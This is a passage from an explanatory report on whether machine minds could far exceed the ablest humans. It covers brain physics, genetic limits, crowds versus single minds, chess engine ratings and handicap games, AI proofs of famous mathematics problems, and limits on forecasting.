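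Motivating people may be harder for a machine. In Sweden, the personality score predicted who became a CEO better than the reasoning score did, and people may not work as hard for a program as for a person they admire. A leader's power also depends on others accepting their authority, which intelligence alone doesn't provide. Even good plans would achieve little if staff ignored the machine. These problems matter less in a firm where machines do most of the work, and trials of AI systems running businesses test such arrangements more directly than any study of human CEOs can.

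The evidence is nevertheless compatible with the two managers in the original example. Suppose that a firm has fixed costs of $95 million and that the first manager produces goods worth $90 million, a loss of $5 million. If each SD of managerial skill adds 10% to that output, a manager two SDs better produces $108 million, for a profit of $13 million. A machine two SDs better still would produce $126 million, for a profit of $31 million. Each step raises output by only a fifth of the original amount, but the first is enough to turn the loss into a profit. The 10% comes from studies of human managers, however, so extending it to the machine is guesswork.

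## What could make one machine mind far more capable than any person?

The managers in these studies differed in skill, but each had a brain that weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on roughly 20 watts. They couldn't enlarge their brains, speed them up or copy them, but the builders of a machine mind could do all three. Speeding it up or copying it would only give the firm the same manager working faster or a thousand copies of that manager, while enlarging it might give the firm a better one.

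### Why brains can't simply grow

The birth canal is the best-known obstacle to a bigger human brain, but Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* describes others that would remain even if surgical delivery removed that one. A larger brain needs longer connections, so signals take longer to cross it. Thicker nerve fibres carry signals faster, but doubling a fibre's width doubles its energy use and raises signal speed by only about 40%, so doubling the speed takes about four times the energy.

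Packing more and smaller nerve cells into the same skull also soon reaches a limit. Nerve cells signal by opening and closing tiny channels, which heat sometimes opens by accident. A thick fibre has so many channels that one accidental opening has no effect, but in a fibre thinner than about 150 to 200 nanometres, one can trigger a false signal. The brain's thinnest fibres probably already produce about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100. Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, concludes that the fibres in the brain's grey matter are close to the physical limit.

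Machines face similar trade-offs at very different sizes. A signal in the fastest nerve fibres travels at about 100 metres a second, so it takes 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain. In optical fibre, a signal crosses a data centre a kilometre wide in 5 microseconds, about a 300th of the time. A data centre that draws a gigawatt uses as much power as 50 million brains.

People also have little time to learn. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours every day would get through about 2.2 billion words in 50 years. Genewein and colleagues mention training datasets of up to three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), about a thousand times as much. People learn far more from each page than present machines do, but when an expert retires, the successor has to learn the subject from the beginning.

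### What digital minds gain

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds that increase as computers become more powerful. They don't say which of these make minds faster or more numerous and which make them reason better, so the last column of this table is this report's interpretation.

| Advantage | Direct effect | How it could improve reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Faster input and output | Reads several books in seconds | Supplies more facts to reason from |
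| Faster thinking | Reaches the same answer sooner | Leaves time to examine more alternatives |
| Larger memory | Keeps more facts in mind at once | Shows connections that a person would miss |
| Moving between computers | Outlives its hardware and can use better machines | Not by itself |
| Exact copying | Provides more workers with the same skills | Not by itself |
| Shared experience | Each copy learns from what the others did | Gives one mind the experience of many careers |

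A larger memory has the clearest effect on the quality of reasoning, while speed helps less directly. If a manager would choose the wrong product to drop after a week's thought, a machine that did the same reasoning in a second would also choose the wrong one, unless it used the time saved to examine the choice further.

Thinking faster helps a mind most when it already reasons well, because its judgement determines how much further ahead it can look. Suppose a chess player considers 30 moves in every position. Thinking a million times faster would let that player look only about four moves further ahead, because 30 × 30 × 30 × 30 is 810,000. A player who can tell at once which three moves deserve attention could look about twelve moves further ahead with the same increase in speed. Genewein and colleagues make the same point about AI in general. They argue that giving more computing power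 to a search that tries everything fails on nearly all serious problems, and that the breakthroughs came from better ways of choosing where to search.

Shared experience also has limits, because a record of what one copy did may not show why it worked. If one copy, working as a manager, cuts prices after hearing that a rival is closing, and sales rise, another copy that reads only the accounts can't tell whether the price cut caused the rise.

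The researcher Neil Lawrence sees an advantage in how slowly people take in and pass on information, because it forces them to form compact ideas of how the world and other people work. A machine that can absorb everything may never need such ideas. Genewein and colleagues reply that machines trained on human writing seem to pick up many human ideas, but say they don't know whether this is enough.

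### Hsu's genetic argument

Faster hardware and bigger memories don't settle whether reasoning itself could be much better than the best human reasoning. Stephen Hsu's genetic argument, the basis for the estimate of 100 standard deviations (SDs) above average, suggests that it could, even in a human brain.

Hsu (2014), in *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits*, assumes that about 10,000 genetic variants affect intelligence, that most of them are rare and slightly harmful, and that their effects add up. If each harmful variant has a frequency of one in ten, an average person carries about 1,000 of them. Someone three standard deviations (SDs) above average in intelligence carries about 900, and someone three SDs below carries about 1,100. With so many variants inherited by chance, nobody has ever come near zero. Hsu thinks that John von Neumann may have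 been six SDs above average, and that some possible genomes would produce a person as far beyond von Neumann as he was beyond a normal person.

Hsu estimates the possible gain with a rule of thumb that N variants leave room for an improvement of about √N SDs, or 100 SDs if N is 10,000. As he acknowledges, the rule doesn't account for how rare the variants are. In his example, one SD corresponds to about 32 variants (the square root of 1,000), so removing all 1,000 would raise a person by about 32 SDs. That is a third of the 100 SDs from the rule of thumb, but still more than twice the 14.25 SDs at which the AI Futures Project's rule places a superintelligence. The number of variants is also uncertain, because Hsu estimated it from the genes of several thousand people and the signal was weaker than the statistical noise.

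Breeders have greatly changed animals and plants by accumulating favourable variants. Wild chickens lay about one egg a month, and farm hens lay almost one a day. *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation* (Hill, 2010) describes a trial in which meat chickens of a 2001 breed weighed 3.95 kg at eight weeks, against 0.81 kg for a 1957 breed on the same feed. Researchers in Illinois have selected maize for oil content since 1896. *Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels in Maize Results in Proxy Selection* reports that after 100 generations, one line had risen to 20% oil and another had fallen to 1%, from a starting 4–6%. Hsu quotes the geneticist James Crow, who put the gap between the high and low lines at 32 times the original standard deviation.

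The assumption that the variants' effects add up is hard to test. If two variants each have a frequency of one in ten, only one person in 100 carries both, so even a strong interaction between them will hardly affect the statistics. Hill therefore warns that genes may not act additively even when the variation among individuals looks additive. All the measurements come from people who carry roughly 1,000 harmful variants, and nobody has seen what removing one more does for a person who has almost none. The gains might shrink long before all the harmful variants are gone, particularly if the physical limits on nerve fibres apply. However, the maize kept responding to selection for 100 generations, and the genes behind its oil content acted almost additively.

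Side effects are the other difficulty. Most genes affect several traits, so a variant that helps one may harm another. Selection for growth left chickens with weak legs, and their bones and joints still don't always keep up with muscle growth, according to *Locomotor Health in Modern Broiler Chickens*. Hill adds that legs improved once breeders selected for them too, but this took generations of birds, many of them lame, and nobody could justify doing the same with children.

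Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025), in *Heritable polygenic editing*, modelled the effects of editing many genetic variants in an embryo at once. In their model, five edits could lower harmful cholesterol by about five standard deviations, and they consider large changes in intelligence conceivable. But they warn that an embryo edited for a very large change in one trait might not survive, and they expect real effects to be smaller than the model predicts.

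If these problems cancelled three-quarters of the 32 SDs, 8 would remain, still more than the 6.3 we would expect of the highest-ranked person alive. I doubt anyone can be certain either way, but Hsu's argument makes it unlikely that the most capable person so far is the best the human design allows.

 It says less about machines, because their designers have no list of faults to remove from a brain that already works.

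### Can many minds replace one better mind?

If a machine can copy itself, enough copies might together do the work of a more capable one, even if no single copy is better than the best person. Chess offers a few tests of this idea with human players. In 1999, the world champion Garry Kasparov played one game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move. He won after 62 moves and four months, and wrote that he had never put as much effort into any other game.

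The crowd played well largely because it was organised. Four young experts recommended moves, and one of them, the 15-year-old Irina Krush, kept a shared record of every suggestion and the best reply to it. From the 10th move to the 50th, the crowd always voted for the move she recommended. Three years earlier, Anatoly Karpov had easily beaten a crowd of online voters.

In 2025, Magnus Carlsen, the top-ranked player, faced a larger crowd of about 143,000 people, who held him to a draw over six and a half weeks (Michigan Public, 2025). Five coaches advised them. Carlsen thought he was slightly better early on, but after that "they didn't give me a single chance", according to TarjeiJS in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*. The crowd nearly lost on the fifth move, when 35% voted for a blunder that would have given away a piece. The blunder failed by only 700 votes. A year earlier,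 the former champion Viswanathan Anand had beaten about 70,000 people in a similar game, as Paul notes in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player*.

A few games can't show how a crowd's strength depends on its size, but arithmetic shows why just adding people may help little. If 101 people vote independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time when each person is right 60% of the time, but only about 2% of the time when each is right 40% of the time. Voting therefore makes results worse on questions that most voters get wrong.

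A crowd can do better by finding its best member, but this gain grows slowly with the crowd's size. On a bell curve, the best of a thousand people is about 3.1 standard deviations above average, the best of a million about 4.75 and the best of a billion about 6, so each thousandfold increase adds less than the one before. A crowd of identical copies gains nothing this way, because all its members are equally able.

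Running many copies of an AI helps when an answer is hard to find but easy to check. If one copy has a 1% chance of solving a problem, 500 independent attempts have a 99% chance of at least one success. If the copies all make the same mistake, or if no copy can solve the problem, 500 attempts are no better than one.

### Do groups have an intelligence of their own?

In 2010, the psychologist Anita Woolley and colleagues gave groups of three people a set of tasks that included visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation. Groups that did well at one task tended to do well at the others, and a single common factor explained 43% of the variation in scores. Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, report that this factor correlated only 0.15 with members' average IQ and 0.19 with the IQ of the cleverest member. Groups scored higher when members shared the talking more equally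 and were better at reading emotions from people's eyes.

Other researchers doubt that the factor is separate from the members' own ability. In studies by Bates and Gupta, the members' average IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. A later analysis by Riedl and colleagues supported Woolley with data from 1,356 groups, but it used only studies from their own research programme. In *g versus c* (2021), Rowe, Hattie and Hester found that the group factor had an average correlation of 0.26 with performance on other group tasks, which explains about 7% of the variation. Four of the studies, with 366 of the 857 groups, took the members' IQ into account. When Rowe tested 29 groups of students for the 2024 paper, two factors fitted the results better than one.

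If Woolley is right, better organisation could make a group of machines much more capable without improving any of them. If Bates and Gupta are right, the group's ability would depend mostly on the ability of each copy. None of these studies compared a group with a single, far more capable mind, so they are weak evidence about whether having more members can make up for such a large difference in ability.

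### Which tasks divide into parts?

AISafety.info points out that companies can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once because people can work on the pieces separately. But no number of people could write an operating system in one minute, and ten thousand average physicists would probably not have invented general relativity. The physics example is an untestable guess. Genewein and colleagues argue that Einstein could not have developed the theory if he had also had to farm or hunt for his food, so even the work of one exceptional mind depends on many others.

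A task divides well when each part needs little information from the rest and someone can easily combine the results, as with checking 5,000 invoices. Deciding how to rescue a failing firm is hard to divide because prices, stock, wages and debts all affect each other. If 12 such factors matter, they form 66 pairs, and the problem could lie in any of them. Three people who study four factors each cover only 18 of those pairs. The other 48 connect factors that different people are studying, so somebody has to notice those connections in meetings or summaries. One mind that could hold all 12 factors at once would not need the meetings or summaries.

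Copies of one AI could communicate with less loss than people do. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee, so a company would need fewer layers of management. However, human groups also benefit from having members who know different things, and it is unclear whether copies of one model can benefit in the same way.

### One intelligence or many?

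A million identical copies will soon have different experiences, as identical twins do. Unlike twins, the copies can merge what they have learned by sharing memories or by averaging the changes that learning makes to each copy. There may be no definite answer to whether the copies form one mind. Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence in a way that avoids this question, but they mention the philosophical view that an organisation can have beliefs and goals that differ from those of its members.

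Whether one machine or a thousand copies run the firm hardly affects its results, as long as they pursue the same plan. But the number of copies matters a great deal when comparing machines with people. A system of a million copies may outperform the most capable manager simply because a million workers outperform one. A fair comparison sets one copy against one person, or the whole system against a large organisation. The system could outperform the organisation through numbers and coordination even if one copy did not outperform one person.

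### The theoretical ceiling

AIXI, the ideal agent with the highest possible Legg-Hutter score, shows what perfect general reasoning would involve. It starts with every computer program that could describe its surroundings and the rewards on offer, and gives shorter programs more weight. After each observation, it lowers the weight of programs that predicted badly. It then calculates each possible plan's average reward across all the programs and takes the first step of the best plan. It explores without being told to, because a plan that reveals something useful brings more reward later.

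No computer can carry this out. AIXI needs each program's prediction to weigh the programs, but some run forever without producing an answer. A program that has run for a year may finish in the next second or never, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine which. Programmers can limit the programs' length and running time, but the amount of computation grows very quickly as the length limit rises. There are about 10^30 programs of 100 bits, and a computer that tested a billion billion of them every second would need 40,000 years. More efficient approximations exist, though Genewein and colleagues still consider them impractical.

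AIXI has the highest average performance across all tasks, but a specialised program can beat it at a particular one. It also cannot represent itself, because it considers only worlds that a computer could simulate, and no computer could simulate AIXI. A 2025 extension of the theory by Meulemans and colleagues deals with this by allowing for worlds that contain other agents of the same kind.

Even AIXI could not know what its observations don't reveal. Suppose a firm's losses have 1,024 equally likely explanations, and each yes-or-no question to the staff can at best halve the list. Finding the right explanation takes ten questions. A perfect reasoner who may ask only five is left with 32 explanations and a one-in-32 chance of guessing correctly. A superior mind can choose better questions than a human manager, but it can't get more than one bit of information from a yes or a no.

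For some computational problems, the work needed to guarantee the best answer seems to grow so fast as the problem gets larger that no realistic computer could finish, however good its program. Genewein and colleagues note that these limits often concern the worst case, and that approximate answers are often good enough in practice.

The known physical limits on any mind leave a lot of room above the brain. At room temperature, erasing one bit of information takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules. The brain's 20 watts is therefore enough for about 7 × 10^21 erasures a second, or some 80 billion for every neuron, while a neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second. Each firing involves many smaller events, so the comparison is rough. The speed of light also limits how quickly the parts of a large machine can work together, and a given space and energy can hold only a limited amount of information.

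Genewein and colleagues caution that one can rarely tell from such limits whether a particular achievement, such as curing ageing, is possible. Time is probably the limit a business would notice first. Experiments that a computer can't simulate accurately have to run in real time, so a manager, human or machine, who wants to know whether customers will buy a new winter coat has to wait for winter.

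## How far have machines passed the best people in games and mathematics?

Physics allows for machines far more capable than the human brain, but only the performance of real machines can show how far anyone has got. Board games provide the longest record, because every game has a clear result and players have kept ratings for decades.

The first complete chess program appeared around 1957 and played like a beginner, with a rating of about 800, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). That rating is rough, because the chart it comes from doesn't give its sources. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but winning one match doesn't show that it deserved a higher rating than his. A machine's rating first passed the highest human rating in 2006, when the program Rybka had 2,902 and Kasparov 2,851. Machines therefore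 took about 49 years to go from beginner to better than the best person. AI Impacts (2020) found that Go took more than 30 years. In draughts, a program could challenge a respectable amateur in 1952, and another beat the second-highest-rated player in history 42 years later. Some tasks went faster. For example, programs that identify objects in photographs took only three years to get from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one.

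Chess engines kept improving at least as fast after they passed the best people. Their ratings rose about 43 points a year between 1957 and 2006, and about 47 a year from then until July 2020, when the best engine was rated 3,558. If human champions had been very close to the limit of chess, progress should have slowed. Better programs were only part of the reason for the gains. Vinding notes that computing power grew about a millionfold while machines went from novice level to beating Kasparov.

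### Two gaps on one scale

Vinding finds that the chess champion is closer to a perfect player than to a beginner, the opposite of what Yudkowsky's picture of the village idiot and Einstein as near neighbours would suggest. He cites estimates that the best possible machine would have a rating of about 3,600, roughly 700 points above the best human. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 700 points below an opponent can expect to score 1.7% of the available game points. An early beginner is rated some 2,500 points below the champion and could expect to score one game point in about 1.8 million games against the champion.

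The same numbers show how strong an engine must be to surpass the best human by as much as the best human surpasses a given weaker player. Magnus Carlsen reached the highest rating of any person, 2,882, in 2014.

| Person at the lower end of the range | Rating | Carlsen's lead | Engine rating needed for an equal lead over Carlsen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early beginner | 300 | 2,582 | 5,464 |
| Novice | 800 | 2,082 | 4,964 |
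| Average player | 1,500 | 1,382 | 4,264 |
| Professional | 2,200 | 682 | 3,564 |

The best chess engine of 2020 was rated 676 points above Carlsen's record. That is almost the same as Carlsen's lead over a professional rated 2,200, but only about a quarter of his lead over an early beginner. Taken at face value, the ratings put the engine as far above the best human as the best human is above the weakest only if the human range is limited to professionals.

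### Why the ratings can't settle it

Human and engine ratings come from separate pools of players, because engines mostly play other engines. Adding 200 points to every engine's rating would not change the predictions for games between engines, but it would increase the lead over Carlsen from 676 points to 876. People have also learned from the machines, and AI Impacts thinks the human record is probably higher than it would have been without them, which makes the lead look smaller.

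Draws cause a more serious problem. Suppose that the weaker player draws a share d of the games and loses all the others. Their score is then d/2 per game, and the Elo formula gives

stronger player's lead = 400 × log10((1 − d/2)/(d/2))

| Games the weaker player draws | Stronger player's lead if it wins all the rest |
|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 798 |
| 1 in 10 | 512 |
| 1 in 2 | 191 |
| 9 in 10 | 35 |

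An engine that never loses a game may therefore be only 35 points ahead of its opponent. Improving the engine would increase that lead only if it made the opponent lose more often. Computer scientists proved in 2007 that neither side can force a win in draughts, so even a perfect player can only draw against someone who makes no losing mistake. Chess is probably the same, though nobody has proved it. The small gap between Carlsen and a perfect player may partly reflect how often good players can draw, and not only how well they understand the game.

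The estimate of 3,600 for a perfect player is doubtful. The best engine was only 42 points below it in 2020, and one rating list later put Stockfish 15 at about 3,620. Rating lists differ, so this doesn't refute the estimate, but AI Impacts knows of no particular upper bound.

### Giving the opponent a piece

Handicaps avoid some of these problems. In Go, the weaker player can start with extra stones on the board, and the number of stones that makes the game even measures the gap. In chess, the stronger side can start without one of its pieces. The person and the machine play each other, so the separate pools no longer matter. Handicaps also give the weaker player a chance to win. If a machine scores 100% in ordinary games, its lead might be 1,000 points or 3,000, but increasing the handicap until both sides score equally gives a definite measure of the gap.

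The developers of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, have trained versions of it for such games. In *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), they estimate that playing without a knight is a handicap equal to about 3 missing pawns, without a rook about 4, and without a queen about 8. The table combines their results with those from a match against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman (Leela Chess Zero, 2024) and a series against the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players at fast chess. Larry Kaufman, also a grandmaster, describes the Nakamura series in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*.

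| Leela starts without | Opponent | Time for each player | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | Lenderman | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | 14 wins, 2 draws, 2 losses |
| A knight | Nakamura | A few minutes (blitz) | Won 14–2 |
| A rook | Nakamura | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| A rook | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
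| A queen | Nakamura | Even less (bullet) | Drawn match |

The fourth result corresponds to a rating of 2,909, higher than Carlsen's record, although Leela played without a rook. Its true lead must therefore be much larger than the gap between those two ratings. Leela Chess Zero (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first titled player with an online blitz rating above 2,500 to outscore Leela over 30 games in which it gave up its queen in return for a knight, a net handicap of about five pawns.

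Nakamura's results against Leela can be used to estimate its rating lead without a handicap. Leela's 14–2 score at knight odds equals a lead of 338 Elo points, and its 9.5–4.5 score with an extra pawn's worth of handicap equals a lead of 130. The extra pawn therefore reduced Leela's lead by about 208 points. If each pawn of handicap had the same effect, the players would be even at about 4.6 pawns, and Leela's lead with no handicap would be about 960 points. But the samples are tiny, and Leela's developers upgraded its hardware between the matches. If Nakamura had won one more of the games he lost at knight odds, the estimated lead would fall to about 630.

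The results also depend on the time limit, because people make more mistakes in three minutes than in three hours. Blitz therefore exaggerates the machine's lead compared with slow chess. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler says that in these games, playing the best moves matters much less than keeping the position tense, even if the engine has to give up more pawns. A machine that starts a rook down would lose to perfect play, so it can win only by choosing positions that people find difficult. Handicap games thus measure how far a machine can outplay people, which is the relevant comparison, and not how close it is to perfect chess.

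### From test questions to open problems

Nobody knows of a similar ceiling in mathematics. No result in a chess game is better than a win, but a mathematician who has proved one theorem can always try a harder one. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) points out that, within a fixed formal system, a program could eventually find every proof that exists by examining all possible proofs in turn. This is hopeless in practice, because even if each line of a 1,000-line proof could be written in only two ways, there would be about 10^301 versions to check. Good mathematicians differ from bad ones in how quickly they find proofs and in which theorems they look for.

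Tests with known answers can show only part of a machine's lead over people. The people who write the problems have already solved them, so a perfect score shows only that a machine can solve what some specialist could solve. A machine slightly better than those specialists and one vastly better could both get that score.

In one such test, the First Proof project, mathematicians contributed ten research problems that they had solved but whose solutions had never appeared online. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, describes how expert referees judged the answers of four AI systems that used models available to the public in May 2026. At least one system produced an acceptable proof for seven of the ten problems, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. The contributors had solved all ten, but each had chosen a problem from their own field. A single mathematician attempting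 all ten would probably have done much worse than the machines.

Problems that nobody had solved provide stronger evidence. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. Hundreds more results followed in October. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with its model Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, implies that prime numbers never stray far from their expected distribution. The Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis are two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each one.

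Many of the best mathematicians had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis for more than 150 years, so their failure is stronger evidence than the lack of an answer to an obscure question would be. The proof is also beyond reasonable doubt. Alpöge wrote it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and the organisations responsible for Lean and its mathematical library confirmed it within a day.

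Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks people will remember the proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken humans in mathematics. He compares it to Move 37, an unexpected move by the program AlphaGo in its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had already written, "This is a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", after the Navier–Stokes result. The comparison with Deep Blue may be apt, because a famous win shows that a machine can beat the best people at something important, but not that it will usually do so. AI Impacts judged that machines did not have the higher chess rating until nine years after that match.

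### Speed

The most direct human comparison is a rival proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. The Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted the 940-page manuscript on the same day as Alpöge's release. Masullo had worked on it for 12 years, according to APPSO's *黎曼猜想一夜被“证明”两次，人类和AI都没赢* (2026). Claude and Alpöge developed their Lean proof between 6 October and 16 November, in about a hundredth of that time.

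That ratio is too uncertain to use as a measure of the lead. Mathematicians raised problems with Masullo's draft, and Vakil said that Masullo would have to resolve them before anyone could accept it, as IANS (2026) reported, so the human time for a complete proof is still unknown. The six weeks may also leave out earlier work, because Alpöge says that he and Claude had been working together for months. In an earlier attempt on a related problem, Claude tried 650 ideas that failed and had 60 other copies of itself check its approaches, according to Scientific American, so a hundredfold lead in speed might come from a faster mind, from many minds, or from both.

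That earlier attempt also shows how quickly expectations became outdated. Claude had proved that at least 67.2% of the relevant zeros lie where the Riemann hypothesis places them. The number theorist James Maynard saw no way to get from such methods to the hypothesis itself, since even 100% would allow rare exceptions. He was judging those methods, not what AI could do, and the later proof took a different route. But few people who read his comment would have expected a full proof before the end of the year.

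### Depth and originality

Mathematicians disagree more about the quality of the machines' work. Alpöge's first version had about 17 million lines of code. He said that the written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted that he was joking and the real length was 60,000 (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

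The length of the proof is better evidence of bad writing than of how far the machine has surpassed people. Five days after the release, researchers at Anthropic published a version with 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 the length of the original. Alpöge himself expected most of the original to be unnecessary. Experts have also been able to follow an October proof by OpenAI of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis and excludes the zeros from part of the region where they might lie. One mathematician called its implications "staggering", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). People can therefore understand at least some of the machines' best work, although no human had found it.

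Both proofs rely on earlier human work, which doesn't by itself make them unoriginal, since human mathematicians build on earlier work too. Number theorists who examined the Riemann proof found that it uses results from nearly every branch of their subject, most of them from the last 50 years. Alpöge describes one early step as a descendant of an argument by the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov. The disproof of the Erdős conjecture also used difficult mathematics that people had created, though the Fields medallist Tim Gowers thinks that no human deserves credit for the solution itself. The range of earlier results used suggests that part of the machine's advantage is breadth, since one system can combine tools that no single specialist has mastered.

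A stricter standard is whether machines create concepts that others build on. In the nineteenth century, Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula solves equations of the fifth degree, and soon afterwards Évariste Galois developed concepts that explain which equations have such formulas. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* observes that mathematicians have essentially forgotten Abel's original proof, while Galois's concepts transformed algebra. So far the machines have settled many questions, as Abel did, but it is less clear that they have created concepts like Galois's. Galois's main work was not published until 14 years after his death, so a few weeks is too short a time to judge the machines' work by this standard.

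De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and argue that a proof must be something people can share, understand and gain insight from. By that definition, Claude's work isn't yet a proof. But the achievement is no smaller under another name. Mathematicians had proved hundreds of theorems of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then ...", and the conclusions of all of them now hold, whether or not anyone understands why. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, makes the stronger argument that understanding and usefulness are inseparable, because people who lack understanding can't work out which questions to ask. This is a good reason to doubt that a list of answers would be enough for people, but it doesn't show that a machine is bad at mathematics, since a machine could in principle have the understanding that its readers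 lack.

The human share of the work is also unclear. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the Riemann proof, unlike other recent results, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding Claude. Alpöge says that Claude far outpaced him near the end. If both accounts are right, a machine working with a very able human surpassed all other mathematicians in November, and nobody has tested how far the machine would have got with an average person.

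### What a solved problem measures

When a machine solves a problem that nobody had solved, this shows only the minimum size of its lead over people. Officials can measure a high jumper's lead by raising the bar, but mathematicians cannot choose a harder open problem of known difficulty, because nobody can tell how difficult an open problem is until someone solves it. A problem's age is a poor guide to its difficulty, since some stay open for 80 years because few people try them.

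Published successes also don't show how often a system fails. Tao complains that companies announce the problems their systems solve but often leave out the number of attempts, the amount of human help and the computing cost. A company that announces 300 solutions might have tried 400 problems and solved three-quarters of them, or tried 30,000 and solved one in a hundred. Either record would be extraordinary for a human mathematician, but they imply very different abilities. First Proof is more informative because its organisers fixed the ten problems in advance.

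Researchers could measure the gap with a version of the chess handicap. They would give machines and human experts the same fresh problems, and allow the humans more and more time until both solved equally many. If experts needed ten years to match what a machine did in a month, the machine would be 120 times as fast. The experiment would be slow and expensive, and for problems that people never solve, it would again give only a minimum for the machine's lead.

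Even this would cover only part of mathematics. Tao considers theory building at least as important as problem solving. He also thinks the most valuable stage comes after a problem is solved, when mathematicians find the right proof to replace the first one and work it into the general theory. In July 2026, the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman predicted that within a few years AI would be superhuman at proposing conjectures and useful definitions as well as proving theorems. No benchmark yet measures how well AI proposes conjectures or definitions, and people posed all of the famous problems that machines solved in 2026.

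## Are the best people already near the limit in prediction, persuasion and strategy?

Machines have far surpassed the best people in chess and mathematics, where the rules are fixed and a computer can check the result. But some researchers think the best people already do nearly as well as any mind could at a manager's less clearly defined tasks, such as predicting who will win an election, persuading a lender to extend a loan, and choosing a plan that may take ten years to succeed. If so, a machine could be far more intelligent than the ablest manager but only slightly better at these tasks.

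François Chollet, an AI researcher known for designing tests of machine intelligence, gave a general argument in March 2026 that the best people are already near the limit. Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* quotes him comparing raising intelligence to "making the ball rounder" rather than making a tower taller. Chollet treats intelligence as a conversion ratio, roughly how well a mind turns information into skill. The ratio has a maximum because no mind can get more out of information than the information contains. A mind close to that maximum can improve only a little, as a ball that is already almost round gains little from more polishing. Chollet accepts that the cleverest people aren't quite at the maximum, and that machines will have faster processing and perfect memory, but he thinks people can get most of those benefits from tools.

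The comparison with a ball doesn't show how close the best people are to the limit. If they already extract 80% of what can be learned from the available information, a perfect mind would extract only a quarter more. If they extract 8%, it would extract 12.5 times as much. Only evidence from particular tasks can show which figure is closer to the truth.

### Irreducible error

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They argue that these tasks have a high irreducible error, which is the part of a prediction error that no reasoner could remove with the information available.

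An election shows how this works. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If p is the best probability that anyone could reach from the evidence, and q is the forecaster's own, then

expected Brier score = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term is the irreducible error. Suppose the evidence gives a candidate a 70% chance of winning. A perfect reasoner says 70% and has an expected score of 0.21, while a person who says 60% has one of 0.22. No machine using the same evidence could improve on that person's expected score by more than 5%.

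A small improvement in the score can still be worth a lot of money. If a contract that pays $1 when the candidate wins costs 60 cents, a buyer who knows the true chance is 70% makes an average profit of 10 cents, a 17% return. The irreducible part of the score also depends on what information is available. If a new poll raised the best estimate of the candidate's chance from 70% to 95%, the irreducible part would fall from 0.21 to 0.05, so a machine could improve its score by finding better evidence as well as by reasoning better.

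*AI Is Not Normal Technology* replies that an apparent limit may apply only to humans. Scientists' predictions of protein shapes stayed at about 40% accuracy until Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold reached about 90%, so most of the earlier error was reducible. However, a protein's chemical sequence largely determines its shape, so the data needed to predict it already existed. Today's data may not contain enough information to predict the result of an election several years away.

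### How chaos limits prediction

Barak and Edelman make a similar argument about long-term strategy. They think elaborate plans soon lose their value, however clever the planner, because companies and countries contain so many people reacting to each other. They compare such systems with the weather, which is chaotic, so tiny errors in measuring its present state grow until they ruin the forecast.

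If errors grow at a steady rate λ, an initial error of e becomes e × e^(λt) after time t, where the second e is the mathematical constant 2.718. A forecast stops being useful when its error reaches the largest one we can tolerate, so

horizon = (1/λ) × ln(tolerated error / initial error)

Suppose errors double every two days, which makes λ about 0.35 per day. A temperature forecast that starts 0.1 degrees off will be 3.2 degrees off after five doublings, or ten days. If 3.2 degrees is the most we can tolerate, the horizon is ten days. Better measurements extend it slowly, because halving the initial error adds only two days.

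| Improvement in the first measurement | Extra days of useful forecast |
|---|---|
| 10 times as precise | 7 |
| 1,000 times | 20 |
| 1,000,000 times | 40 |

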